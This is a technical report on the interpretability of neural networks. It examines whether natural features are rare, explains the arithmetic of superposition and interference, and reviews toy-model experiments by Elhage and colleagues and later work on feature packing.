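# How rare natural features are in image and text data, and why rare features seldom interfere in neural networks

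## The claim, and what counts as a rare feature

At each layer, a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work rests on the idea that most of the properties a network could usefully detect are absent from most of the data it processes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the best-known statement of this idea. They write that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog head, and that most tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model cuts its text) do not refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a clause describing music. This rarity would explain how a network can store more properties than it has numbers, because two properties that rarely appear together can share the same numbers with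 little interference.

Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are rare rather than counting how often features such as edges or dog heads occur. They used artificial data because nobody has a list of a real network's true features to check results against, and they built the data on three assumptions: features are rare, they far outnumber neurons, and some matter more than others. They say that many features "seem to be sparse" and cite the section "Why Sparseness?" in Olshausen and Field's *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), a paper on how cells in the visual cortex might encode natural images. Their figure for real language models is a guess. Such models know about people with only modest public presences, including several of the paper's own authors, who "presumably" come up in far fewer than one token in a million. They list whether anyone can estimate the sparsity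 of features in real models as an open question.

Later papers have repeated the assumption with varying care. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) call it a "long-standing hypothesis", cite the same section of the 1997 paper, and acknowledge that they have a limited understanding of what features language models contain. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) calls sparse activity "a characteristic of most online text data" in a parenthesis, without a citation. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) list the assumption as key to the 2022 model. They also support something similar by noting that JPEG compression works because a few components out of a large set are enough to describe an image. This is evidence of sparse structure in images, but JPEG components are simple wave patterns,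 so it doesn't show that features such as dog heads or mentions of pizza are also sparse.

### A neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, labeled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers looked at images optimized to make the neuron fire and found eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no visual pattern that the cats and cars shared.

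A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of "feature" and tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, which they concede is slightly circular. The first, simpler definition is enough for counting how often features occur, since anyone can count cat faces in photographs without examining a network.

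Later layers could not distinguish a cat from a car using 4e:55 alone, but a feature can correspond to a pattern across several neurons in a layer. In an invented example, a cat face raises 4e:55 and a second neuron equally, while a car front raises 4e:55 and a third neuron equally. If each neuron is an axis, each feature is a direction in the space of activations. A later layer can detect a cat by measuring how far the activations extend along the cat direction. The cat and car directions overlap because they share a neuron, so a car on its own produces a cat reading at half strength, an error called interference.

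With three neurons and two features, the network could have avoided the overlap. Overlap becomes unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions, because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more than *d* features by using directions that overlap slightly. Each overlap can be small because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

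A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple counterexample. If two features each have their own neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, no two of which ever occur together, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of them, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues for keeping the two terms separate for this kind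 of reason. Polysemanticity is something we observe in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it, probably the right one in many cases.

### The 2020 version: features that do not co-occur

*Zoom In* also contains an earlier, slightly different form of the argument. In one of InceptionV1's later middle layers, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, using wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. They expected the next layer to contain another pure car detector, but the network instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car neuron before this mixing, they thought the sharing was in some sense deliberate, and they named it superposition. They argued that sharing saves neurons for more important tasks, and that as long as cars and dogs do not co-occur, a later layer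 can still retrieve the dog feature accurately.

This condition concerns a pair of features, and neither has to be rare. Two features that share neurons collide when both are active at once. Cars and dogs could each appear in a third of all photographs and still share neurons without colliding, as long as they never appeared in the same photograph. A cat's eyes and whiskers may both be rare, but if they shared neurons they would collide nearly every time either appeared, because they almost always appear together. How often collisions happen therefore depends on which features share neurons as well as on how common each feature is.

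Elhage and colleagues offer one observation from a real network to support the version based on rarity. In InceptionV1, the fraction of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Deeper layers detect higher-level features, such as floppy ears instead of edges, and floppy ears should be less common than edges. If rarity encourages features to share neurons, there should be more sharing in deeper layers. The observation fits, but they again assumed that floppy ears are rarer. That assumption is also in slight tension with their own list, which includes both horizontal edges and dog heads as examples of features that most positions lack.

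### Rare per what?

Whether a photograph of a dog leaning out of a car window breaks the 2020 condition depends on whether one counts over whole photographs or small patches. The whole photograph contains both a dog and a car, but most small patches of it contain only one or neither.

The choice of unit also decides whether a single feature counts as rare. Suppose a layer divides each photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 positions, and one photograph in ten contains a dog head covering four of them. The dog head's firing rate *p*, the share of units on which a feature is present or active, is 10% per image but only 0.1 × 4/196, or about 0.2%, per position. The same feature is therefore fairly common when counted by image and rare when counted by position. A frequency means very little unless it is reported with its unit of counting (an image position, a whole image, a token, a document).

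Features can interfere with each other only within the same set of activations. An image network like InceptionV1 computes a separate set for each position, and a language model computes one for each token, so positions and tokens are the natural units for studying interference. This supports the choice of units Elhage and colleagues made, but doesn't fully settle the question, because activations also carry information from elsewhere. A neuron deep in an image network responds to a wide area around its position, so a dog head can register at positions next to the dog. A language model's activations at one token draw on the tokens before it.

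In text, a feature's rate can depend heavily on whether we count by document or by token. If a person's name appears in one document in a thousand, and takes up three tokens out of a thousand in those documents, its rate is three tokens in a million. That is about 333 times lower than its rate by document. Other features have about the same rate either way. Shi and colleagues give "is written in French" as an example of a feature, and it holds at every token of a French document. If 2% of documents are French and they are of average length, the feature is active on about 2% of tokens.

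How rare a feature is also depends on how narrowly it is defined. Olah and colleagues found that curve detectors come in families, with each member responding to curves at one orientation. If 8% of positions contain a curve, and a family of eight detectors splits the orientations evenly, each detector fires on about 1% of positions. Dividing features this way makes each one rarer, but the number of detectors active at a given position stays the same.

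### How often one fires, and how many fire together

Picture a large spreadsheet with a row for every unit (every token, say) and a column for every feature, holding a 1 wherever the feature is present and a 0 elsewhere. The average of a column is that feature's firing rate. The sum of a row is the load *k*, the number of features active at once on that unit. Both come from the same 1s, so the average load must equal the sum of all the firing rates:

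average *k* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Ten thousand features that each fire on 0.5% of tokens give an average load of 50 active features per token, whether or not the features are independent. In *Sparse coding*, Foldiak and Endres (2008) make the same distinction for neurons, separating the selectivity of one neuron across many stimuli from the share of neurons active for one stimulus. The averages of these two quantities are equal for on/off neurons but can differ for graded measures of activity.

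Two datasets can have the same average number of active features per token but distribute them very differently. If all ten thousand features fire on the same 0.5% of tokens, the average is still 50, but one token in 200 has all ten thousand active and the rest have none. Foldiak and Endres use the example of perfectly correlated neurons to show that selective neurons do not guarantee a sparse code.

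Ivanitskiy and colleagues use color to show what happens when too many features are present at once. They store red, green and blue as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Every mixture of at most two of these colors has its own point in the plane, but a mixture of all three can share its point with another mixture. For example, a dark red (one third red, no green or blue) has the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so no later layer could distinguish them.

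The word "sparsity" is used for both quantities, which causes confusion. Elhage and colleagues define a feature's sparsity as *S* = 1 − *p*, so a feature that rarely fires has high sparsity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues follow mathematicians in using the word for the number of active features, and note the awkward result that a vector is more sparse when its sparsity is smaller.

### Finding a trained network's features

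Researchers can count dog heads using labeled photographs, but they have to find a trained network's own features before they can measure how often those features fire. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a set of activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and sets the negative ones to zero. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their latents. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total size of the latents. The second penalty pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, using between 512 and 131,072 latents. They looked for a sparse description because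 they already believed the features were sparse, so a low firing rate among latents is weaker evidence of rare features than it appears. The size penalty also discourages latents that fire often (dense latents, by a common convention, fire on more than 10% of tokens), and Shi and colleagues note that the autoencoder may do better by leaving a frequent feature out. A latent also may not match a feature that the network uses.

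### Three claims

In the artificial data of 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly gave every feature the same firing rate and drew each one independently. Under those conditions a single number fixes how rare each feature is, how often any two coincide and how many are active on average. Natural data offer no such guarantee, and the argument for superposition needs evidence on each of these:

1. A given feature is rare, on the unit for which the network computes its activations.
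2. A given pair of features rarely coincides. Two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens meet on one token in ten thousand. If they always occur together, they meet on one in a hundred.
3. The load is small compared with the number of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write this as an inequality: far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

Writers easily conflate these ideas. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) starts from the premise that only a small subset of features is active on any input, and concludes that most potential collisions do not happen. That inference is fair for a typical pair of features, but particular pairs could still collide constantly. Many features can also be active at once even if each one is rare. A million features that each fire on one token in a thousand would average a thousand active features per token,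 and the 2022 assumptions include both that features are rare and that there are an enormous number of them.

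## Theory: the arithmetic of rare features sharing space

Suppose a network has one number available and two features it could store there: whether an image patch contains a cat, and whether it contains a car. It could use the number for cats and ignore cars. Or it could store both, adding 1 for a cat and subtracting 1 for a car, so that a later layer reads a positive number as a cat and a negative number as a car. This fails only on patches that contain both, where the two contributions cancel and the number is 0, as it is for a patch with neither.

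Shi and colleagues compare these options for on/off features that appear independently, each with firing rate *p*. A network that ignores cars makes an error whenever a car appears, so its average squared error is *p*. A network that shares the number gets both features wrong whenever they appear together, which happens at a rate of *p*², so its average squared error is 2*p*². Sharing gives a lower error whenever *p* is below ½, and its relative advantage grows as the features get rarer. At *p* = 10%, sharing has a fifth of the error of ignoring cars, and at *p* = 0.1% it has one five-hundredth.

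The benefit of representing a feature grows in proportion to its frequency *p*, while the harm from collisions between two such features grows in proportion to how often they occur together, which is *p*² if they are independent. The ratio of harm to benefit is therefore proportional to *p* and shrinks towards zero as features become rarer. If the features are not independent, their actual rate of co-occurrence replaces *p*².

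The network that ignores cars could reduce its error to *p*(1 − *p*) by always outputting the average, *p*, instead of zero. This would move the threshold from ½ to ⅓, but the change is negligible for features that fire on 1% of positions.

### Why a linear network gains nothing from rarity

The shared scheme needs a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, to read the number correctly. When a patch contains only a cat, the number is +1, so the cat reading is 1 and the car reading, which flips the sign, is −1. The ReLU changes that −1 into a correct 0. Without it, the car reading stays at −1 even though there is no car and no collision. This error occurs every time a cat appears alone, so the average error grows in proportion to *p*, as the gain from sharing does, and rarity doesn't affect which is larger.

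Shi and colleagues show that the best linear prediction of either feature from the shared number explains exactly half of that feature's variance, whatever the value of *p*. Even the best linear read-out therefore leaves as much variance unexplained as storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other. More generally, if a network stores *n* uncorrelated features of equal variance in *m* dimensions, any linear read-out leaves at least *n* − *m* features' worth of variance unexplained, which is what the network would lose by storing *m* of them perfectly and dropping the rest.

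Researchers often look for features in a trained network with a linear probe, a linear model trained to read one feature from the activations. Shi and colleagues point out that a low probe score need not mean the feature is missing, because a later layer with a ReLU might read it almost perfectly.

### Feature benefit and interference

Elhage and colleagues analyze a model with *n* features, whose values are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. Each feature has a direction *W*ᵢ in a space of *m* dimensions, and the activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover each feature, the model takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and adds a constant bias, *b*ᵢ. The loss is the squared error summed over features, each weighted by its importance, *I*ᵢ.

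Without a ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − |*W*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ (*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues call the left-hand sum feature benefit. It falls to zero as a feature's direction reaches length 1, where the model stores the feature at full strength. The right-hand sum is interference, which grows with the squared overlap between every pair of directions. The firing rate appears in neither sum, which also shows why rarity doesn't help a linear model.

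With a ReLU on the output, they group the inputs by how many features are active:

*L* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ *L*₀ + *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ *L*₁ + *p*²(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻² *L*₂ + … + *p*ⁿ *L*ₙ

Here *L*₁ is the loss summed over the inputs with exactly one active feature, *L*₂ is the loss summed over the inputs with two, and so on. The term for blank inputs, *L*₀, only penalizes positive biases. If an active feature has the value 1, the next term is

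*L*₁ = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(|*W*ᵢ|² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ · *W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

This has the same two parts as the linear loss, but the overlap is now inside a ReLU, so a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss. That is why opposite directions work for cats and cars. A sufficiently negative bias can also cancel small positive overlaps. With an overlap of 0.1 and a bias of −0.1, an absent feature reads as exactly 0, but a present feature reads as 0.9 instead of 1.

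Collisions affect only *L*₂ and later terms, which carry a factor of *p*² or smaller. For example, if red, green and blue are stored 120 degrees apart, each pair overlaps by −½, so a ReLU recovers any single color exactly and errors occur only when colors mix. Elhage and colleagues conclude that *L*₀ and *L*₁ dominate as features become rare. This is correct under the important condition that the number of features is fixed.

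### How rare is rare enough for two features?

The cat and car features above were equally important. Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance of one feature and compared three solutions: keep one feature, keep the other, or store both in opposite directions. They found sharp boundaries between the regions where each solution is best.

The following calculation of that boundary is new to this report. It uses their data distribution, in which an active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1. Let cats have importance 1 and cars importance *I* ≤ 1, and let the shared scheme have no bias.

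If the model shares, it makes errors only when both features are active. Suppose the cat feature has the value 0.7 and the car feature 0.4. The stored number is 0.3, so the cat reads as 0.3 and the car as 0. Both readings are off by 0.4, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two uniform values has a mean square of 1/6, so the cost of sharing is

*p*²(1 + *I*)/6

If the model drops the car feature, its best constant guess is the average, *p*/2. What remains is the variance of the car feature, so the cost is

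*I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4)

Sharing wins when the first expression is smaller than the second, which happens when

*p* < 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*)

For equally important features the threshold is 4/7, so sharing space is worthwhile even when each feature is present slightly more than half the time. The threshold falls to 0.16 at *I* = 0.1 and to about 0.02 at *I* = 0.01, because adding a less important feature brings less gain, but its collisions damage the important one just as much. When *I* is small the threshold is close to 2*I*, so a feature with a thousandth of its partner's importance is worth adding only if both fire on less than about 0.2% of inputs.

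This compares only two solutions, and a better one could exist. Shi and colleagues describe an exact calculation for the version without biases, which Tom McGrath published as a comment on the 2022 paper. He found an additional "confused feature" regime, where the best solution can store both features in the same direction if they are common and important. This happens when the features are far from rare, so it doesn't affect the case for rare features sharing space.

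### Dividing a limited number of dimensions

With many features of varying importance, the question is which of them should share. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it uses:

*C*ᵢ = |*W*ᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and the cat and car features on their shared line each have a capacity of ½. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most *m*.

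At the best allocation, a little extra capacity reduces the loss by the same amount for every partly stored feature, because otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss. Features that would reduce the loss by more than this even at a full dimension keep the full dimension, and features that would reduce it by less even from the start get nothing. When each addition of capacity helps less than the last, it is better to spread capacity across features, so some can be partly stored. If each addition instead helps more than the last, concentrating capacity is better, and every feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

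To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues study a small model that has to predict a weighted sum of squared feature values, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. Its average loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (|*W*ᵢ|² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

where *v*ᵢ is the importance of a feature and κ is its kurtosis, a measure of how far its variation comes from occasional large values. The two sums are feature benefit and interference again, and kurtosis multiplies only the benefit. If a feature is zero except on a fraction *p* of inputs, its kurtosis is proportional to 1/*p* (it is 9/(5*p*) when the active values are uniform around zero). Interference therefore loses weight relative to benefit roughly in proportion to *p*, which is the *p* against *p*² argument in a different form.

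In this model, returns diminish only when the kurtosis is above 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution. For uniformly distributed values, this requires *p* below 0.6. Below that threshold, the rarer the features are, the more their importances can differ while they still share space. At *p* = 0.5, features share only if their importances are within a factor of 1.3 of one another. The factor rises to 8.5 at *p* = 0.1 and about 90 at *p* = 0.01.

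These numbers come from this one model with independent features, and I wouldn't expect the cut-off of 0.6 to carry over to real networks. Capacity also describes only geometry and, as Shi and colleagues note, doesn't determine how accurately a later layer can read a feature. The layout also varies between models. The squaring model puts all its shared features into one large block, while the ReLU model of 2022 tends to form small groups that don't interfere with each other. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, prove that once the features in the ReLU model use up all the capacity, they must divide into such groups, each in its own subspace. They also warn that features may share dimensions for reasons other than rare co-occurrence. For example, a network might store the days of the week in the same dimensions because their cyclic order is useful.

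### A hundred rare features at once

Any particular pair or small group of rare features seldom fires together, but a layer with many such features can still have many active at once. Consider a layer with *m* = 4,096 dimensions and a million independent features, each with a firing rate of 0.0001. A given pair fires together about once in 100 million inputs. But there are roughly 500 billion possible pairs, so thousands of them fire together on a typical input. The average load is 100 active features, which form 4,950 pairs.

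The important terms in the expansion by number of active features are different here. With 20 features at *p* = 1%, about 98% of inputs have at most one active feature, so *L*₀ and *L*₁ cover most of the data. With a million features at *p* = 0.01%, each feature is a hundred times rarer, but inputs have about 100 active features on average, and an input with at most one practically never occurs. The terms that matter are therefore those around *L*₁₀₀.

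Splitting the features into small separate groups would not make enough room either. Opposite pairs fit two features into each dimension, and pentagons fit two and a half. This layer has to fit 244 per dimension, so most features must overlap slightly with many others.

Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, a rough unpublished note, works out how large the resulting error is when the directions are random. The overlap between two random directions of length 1 averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*m*, or about 0.016 here. If a feature is absent, its reading is the sum of its overlaps with the *k* active features. Some of these are positive and some negative, so they largely cancel, and the sum grows with √*k* instead of *k*. The noise in each reading is therefore about

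√(*k*/*m*)

When the load is 100, the noise is 0.16, compared with a signal of 1 for a feature that is present. If the firing rate rises to 0.001, the load is 1,000 and the noise is 0.49.

This calculation assumes that the contributions of active features simply add. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for this in an image model, where the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball came close to the activations for a picture of both.

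Even noise of 0.16 can produce many false detections across a million readings. If the noise followed a bell curve and a later layer treated every reading above 0.5 as a detection, nearly 700 absent features would pass along with the hundred real ones. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would reduce the false alarms to about one in every six or seven inputs, but would also miss roughly ten of the hundred features present. So the layer is usable with a strongly negative bias and some tolerance for error. At a load of 1,000 it isn't usable in this way, because a cut-off of 0.5 would let through about 156,000 absent features.

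When features are independent and equally common, training can improve only slightly on random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of directions of equal length. When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound implies a mean squared overlap of at least about 1/*m*, which random directions already achieve. Training can still put the largest overlaps on pairs of features that never occur together, but only if the features are not independent.

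For on/off features with directions of length 1, the squared noise is *p*(1/*C* − 1), where *C* is a feature's capacity, or about *p*/*C* when *C* is small. In this layer each feature has 4,096/1,000,000 of a dimension, or about 0.4%. A firing rate of 0.01% is about a fortieth of that, while a rate of 0.1% is about a quarter. A feature is therefore rare enough to share when its firing rate is well below its share of a dimension, *m*/*n*, so the more features a network stores, the rarer they all have to be.

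### How many dimensions a load requires

Mathematicians had studied nearly the same problem under the name of compressed sensing. Given a list of *n* numbers of which at most *k* are nonzero, they asked how many weighted sums of those numbers are enough to recover the whole list. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, restate the classical answer for features and neurons: a number of dimensions of order

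*k* log(*n*/*k*)

is enough to recover every such list exactly. The total number of features appears only inside a logarithm. A network could add a huge number of features at little cost, provided they were so rare that the load stayed the same.

Edmonds gives a counting argument for why the requirement takes this form. There are about 2¹⁴⁶⁸ ways to choose 100 active features from a million, so a layer of on/off neurons would need at least 1,468 of them to give each combination its own pattern. A load of 1,000 would require about 11,400, more than the 4,096 in the example. Real activations can take many values, so this isn't a strict limit on a real layer, but it shows how the amount of information grows with the load.

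The classical result relies on a decoder called basis pursuit, which finds the feature values with the smallest total size that reproduce the activations exactly. An ordinary layer only takes weighted sums, adds a bias and applies a function like a ReLU. Garg and colleagues therefore study how many dimensions a fixed linear read-out needs to be accurate for every feature, on every input with at most *k* active features. They prove that on the order of *k*² log *n* dimensions are enough, and that nearly as many are necessary. In the example, a tenfold increase in *k* raises the compressed sensing requirement about 7.5 times and the linear requirement about a hundredfold.

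The extra factor of *k* comes from combinations of features whose overlaps all have the same sign and add up. On a typical input, the overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. The largest overlap among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions is around 0.12, so a hundred active features could shift a reading by at most about 12, compared with a typical error of 0.16.

Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the read-out barely reduces the requirement. The ReLU was decisive in the two-feature case, but the *p* against *p*² argument there concerns the average over inputs, so the read-out can fail completely on the few inputs where features collide. Garg and colleagues allow no failures. The average is probably more relevant for a network trained on average loss, unless the combinations that cause failures are common in the data.

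### Computing is more expensive than storing

Besides storing features and reading them back, a network has to compute new ones, such as a dog head from a floppy ear and a snout. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it outputs more features than it has neurons.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a limit on how many features a network can compute for simple tasks, such as producing a list of features that are each active only when two particular inputs are both active. The proof counts the possible orders of the list. It should be possible to choose weights that produce the list in any order, and a list of *N* outputs has *N*! orders, so the weights must hold at least about *N* log *N* bits. A layer of *m* neurons has about *m*² weights, each with a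 limited number of bits, so it can compute at most on the order of *m*²/log *m* features. For 4,096 neurons this is about 1.4 million, ignoring an unknown constant factor. By contrast, the number of features that the same neurons could store without computing them grows exponentially with *m*.

This limit applies even when only two input features are active at a time, so rarity does not remove it. Shi and colleagues note that the limit covers a family of tasks, and a particular task in that family may need far fewer neurons.

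*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute with shared neurons. Detecting every pair among *n* on/off features with a separate neuron for each pair would take almost 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features. The paper instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To check whether a pair is active, a later layer averages all the neurons connected to both of its members. Any one of these neurons may have fired because of other features, but those false signals mostly average out if few features are active. Even when the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows only with the square root of *n*, up to logarithmic factors.

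In the proof by Hänni and colleagues, the error when one member of a pair is active grows with the square of the number of active features. Small errors also build up over many layers, so they insert extra layers that clean up the signal. The width of that deeper network also grows with the square of the number of active features. The resources needed for Adler and Shavit's construction grow faster. Extending it from two active features to *k* multiplies them by about *k*2ᵏ and a logarithmic factor, and at *k* = 10 the *k*2ᵏ part is already 10,240. These growth rates apply to particular designs, and better designs may exist.

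The constructions are also far from practical sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that one logarithmic factor in the result by Hänni and colleagues, the eighth power of log *n*, is about 25 billion for a million features. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every pair readable, so a network does not necessarily use every feature that a later layer could read.

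They also acknowledge that their results depend on every input having few active features. Real networks may use some dense features, and the evidence available in 2024 left it unclear to them whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse.

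## Experiments on synthetic features of known frequency

Researchers can test this arithmetic by inventing features and choosing how often each one fires. These experiments can show that a network trained on features with a given firing rate stores them in superposition. Because the researchers choose that rate, the results aren't evidence of how often natural features such as edges, dog heads or mentions of pizza fire.

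Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU model whose loss the previous section took apart. In matrix form, it compresses a list of feature values *x* from *n* numbers to *m* and rebuilds it as

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

After training, a feature's direction has a length near 1 if the model stores the feature and near 0 if the model has dropped it. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a version without the ReLU, which stored only the *m* most important features, whatever the firing rate.

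### From two features to five in two dimensions

In the smallest demonstration, a model has two dimensions in which to store five features of varying importance. When every feature is always present, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity (a firing rate of 20%), it stores the four most important as two opposite pairs. At 90% sparsity, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

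Collisions, in which two or more of the five independent features are active at once, fall from about 26% of inputs at a firing rate of 20% to about 8% at a rate of 10%. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, so even a feature that fires alone produces a weak false reading in each of its neighbors. Opposite pairs avoid this error. In the pentagon, the model learns a slightly negative bias that removes part of the error but also lowers the true readings, and it lengthens its directions to compensate.

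A larger run used 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. When features were always present, the model gave each of the top five its own dimension and used the bias to output the average value of each of the other fifteen. As the firing rate fell, the less important features began to share dimensions while the most important ones kept their own. At the lowest rates, all the features shared dimensions. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions gave essentially the same result.

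### The phase diagram

Many features change position at once in those runs, so it is hard to see what determines the outcome for any one of them. Elhage and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the firing rate of both from 100% to 1%. For each combination they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

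Training produced all three solutions described earlier, with the two features sharing the dimension only at lower firing rates. The borders between the regions where each solution appears are sharp and agree well with a map calculated from formulas. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. As the firing rate falls, the losses of two arrangements cross, and the best arrangement switches directly from one to the other. Similar borders appeared with three features in two dimensions.

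The map describes the best solutions more reliably than the result of any single training run. Training does not easily move a model from one arrangement to another, and for some of the two-dimensional experiments Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the best result.

### Four hundred equal features

To see how far the packing goes, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 features in 30 dimensions, all equally important and equally common. They measured the number of dimensions per stored feature as

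*D*\* = *m* / Σᵢ |*W*ᵢ|²

The sum is roughly the number of features stored, since a stored feature contributes about 1 and a dropped one about 0.

*D*\* stays at ½ over a wide range of firing rates rather than falling smoothly as features get rarer. In that range the model arranges its features in opposite pairs, so it stores only about 60 of the 400. At lower rates it packs features more tightly, and the capacities of individual features cluster at particular fractions, such as 2/5 of a dimension for a feature in a pentagon and 3/8 for one in a square antiprism (eight points in three dimensions). Storing all 400 would require an average of 0.075 dimensions per feature.

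The total number of features had little effect on how many the model stored, as long as the total was much larger than the number of dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number stored. This makes sense because a dropped feature has no direction and so can't interfere with anything, which means only the features the model keeps add to the load.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometry was partly peculiar to their model, calling it perhaps "too elegant to be true". Ivanov and colleagues have since repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 3,200 runs of 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and firing rates from 100% down to 1%. The models used nearly all of their capacity in every run, a condition that forces features to divide into separate groups. The division was slightly less clean at the lowest firing rates, where a few features spread across several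 groups. Even the lowest rate tested is far above the one-in-a-million rates that Elhage and colleagues guessed for some features of language models.

### When one feature is rarer than the rest

Every run so far gave all features the same firing rate. Elhage and colleagues also took five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each firing on 5% of inputs, and changed the rate of just one. The other four directions moved away from it when it became more common and toward it when it became rarer. Once it fired on about 2% of inputs, or about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best solution changed from a pentagon to two opposite pairs made up of the four common features, and the rare feature was dropped.

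This result complicates the claim that rare features are easy to store. Five features that all fired on 2% of inputs should still fit as a pentagon, since they would collide even less often than at 5%. The rare feature is dropped because it is rarer than the other four. In a pentagon, every firing of any feature produces weak false readings, so the error from this arrangement depends mostly on the four common features. Dropping the rare feature causes error only when that feature fires. As it becomes rarer, the error from dropping it shrinks, while the error from the pentagon hardly changes. Rarity across all features reduces interference, but a feature that is rarer than the others is also less worth storing. The factor of 2.5 applies to this very cramped case, and with more dimensions a rare feature could have a direction that overlaps less with the common ones.

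Ivanov and colleagues also tried unequal rates, with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions. As in their equal-rate runs, they report that each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its direction within its group. But these runs provide very little evidence about rare features, because the sparsities ranged only from 0.1 to 0.9, so even the rarest features fired on 10% of inputs. The data were crowded. If the features were spread evenly over that range, an average input would have 512 active features, twice the number of dimensions.

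### Frequencies that follow a power law

The frequencies of natural features probably differ by far more than a factor of 2.5 or even 9. In text, a word's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank (Zipf's law). Several toy experiments use feature firing rates of the same form, with *p*ᵢ proportional to *i*^(−α).

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) classifies what can happen when each feature has its own firing rate. It uses an effective number of stored features, *r*, defined from the lengths of their directions. If *r* is at most *m*, the stored features can all be at right angles. If *r* is between *m* and *n*, directions must overlap and the model still drops some features, which the paper calls partial representation. In full representation, *r* equals *n*.

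Widening a model should reduce its loss by different amounts at the two extremes. At one extreme, often called weak superposition, the model represents each of the *m* most frequent features in its own dimension and drops the rest. If the features are equally important, the loss is proportional to the sum of the dropped features' firing rates, which for α above 1 shrinks roughly as *m*^(1−α). Doubling the width then reduces the loss by about 29% when α = 1.5, but only 7% when α = 1.1. At the other extreme, strong superposition, the model stores every feature and the loss comes from overlaps. The squared overlap between two directions averages about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the loss, almost regardless of α.

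Researchers compared this kind of toy model with four families of open language models. They found strong superposition in all four, and losses that matched the toy model's predictions. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many language models of different sizes, also matched those predictions.

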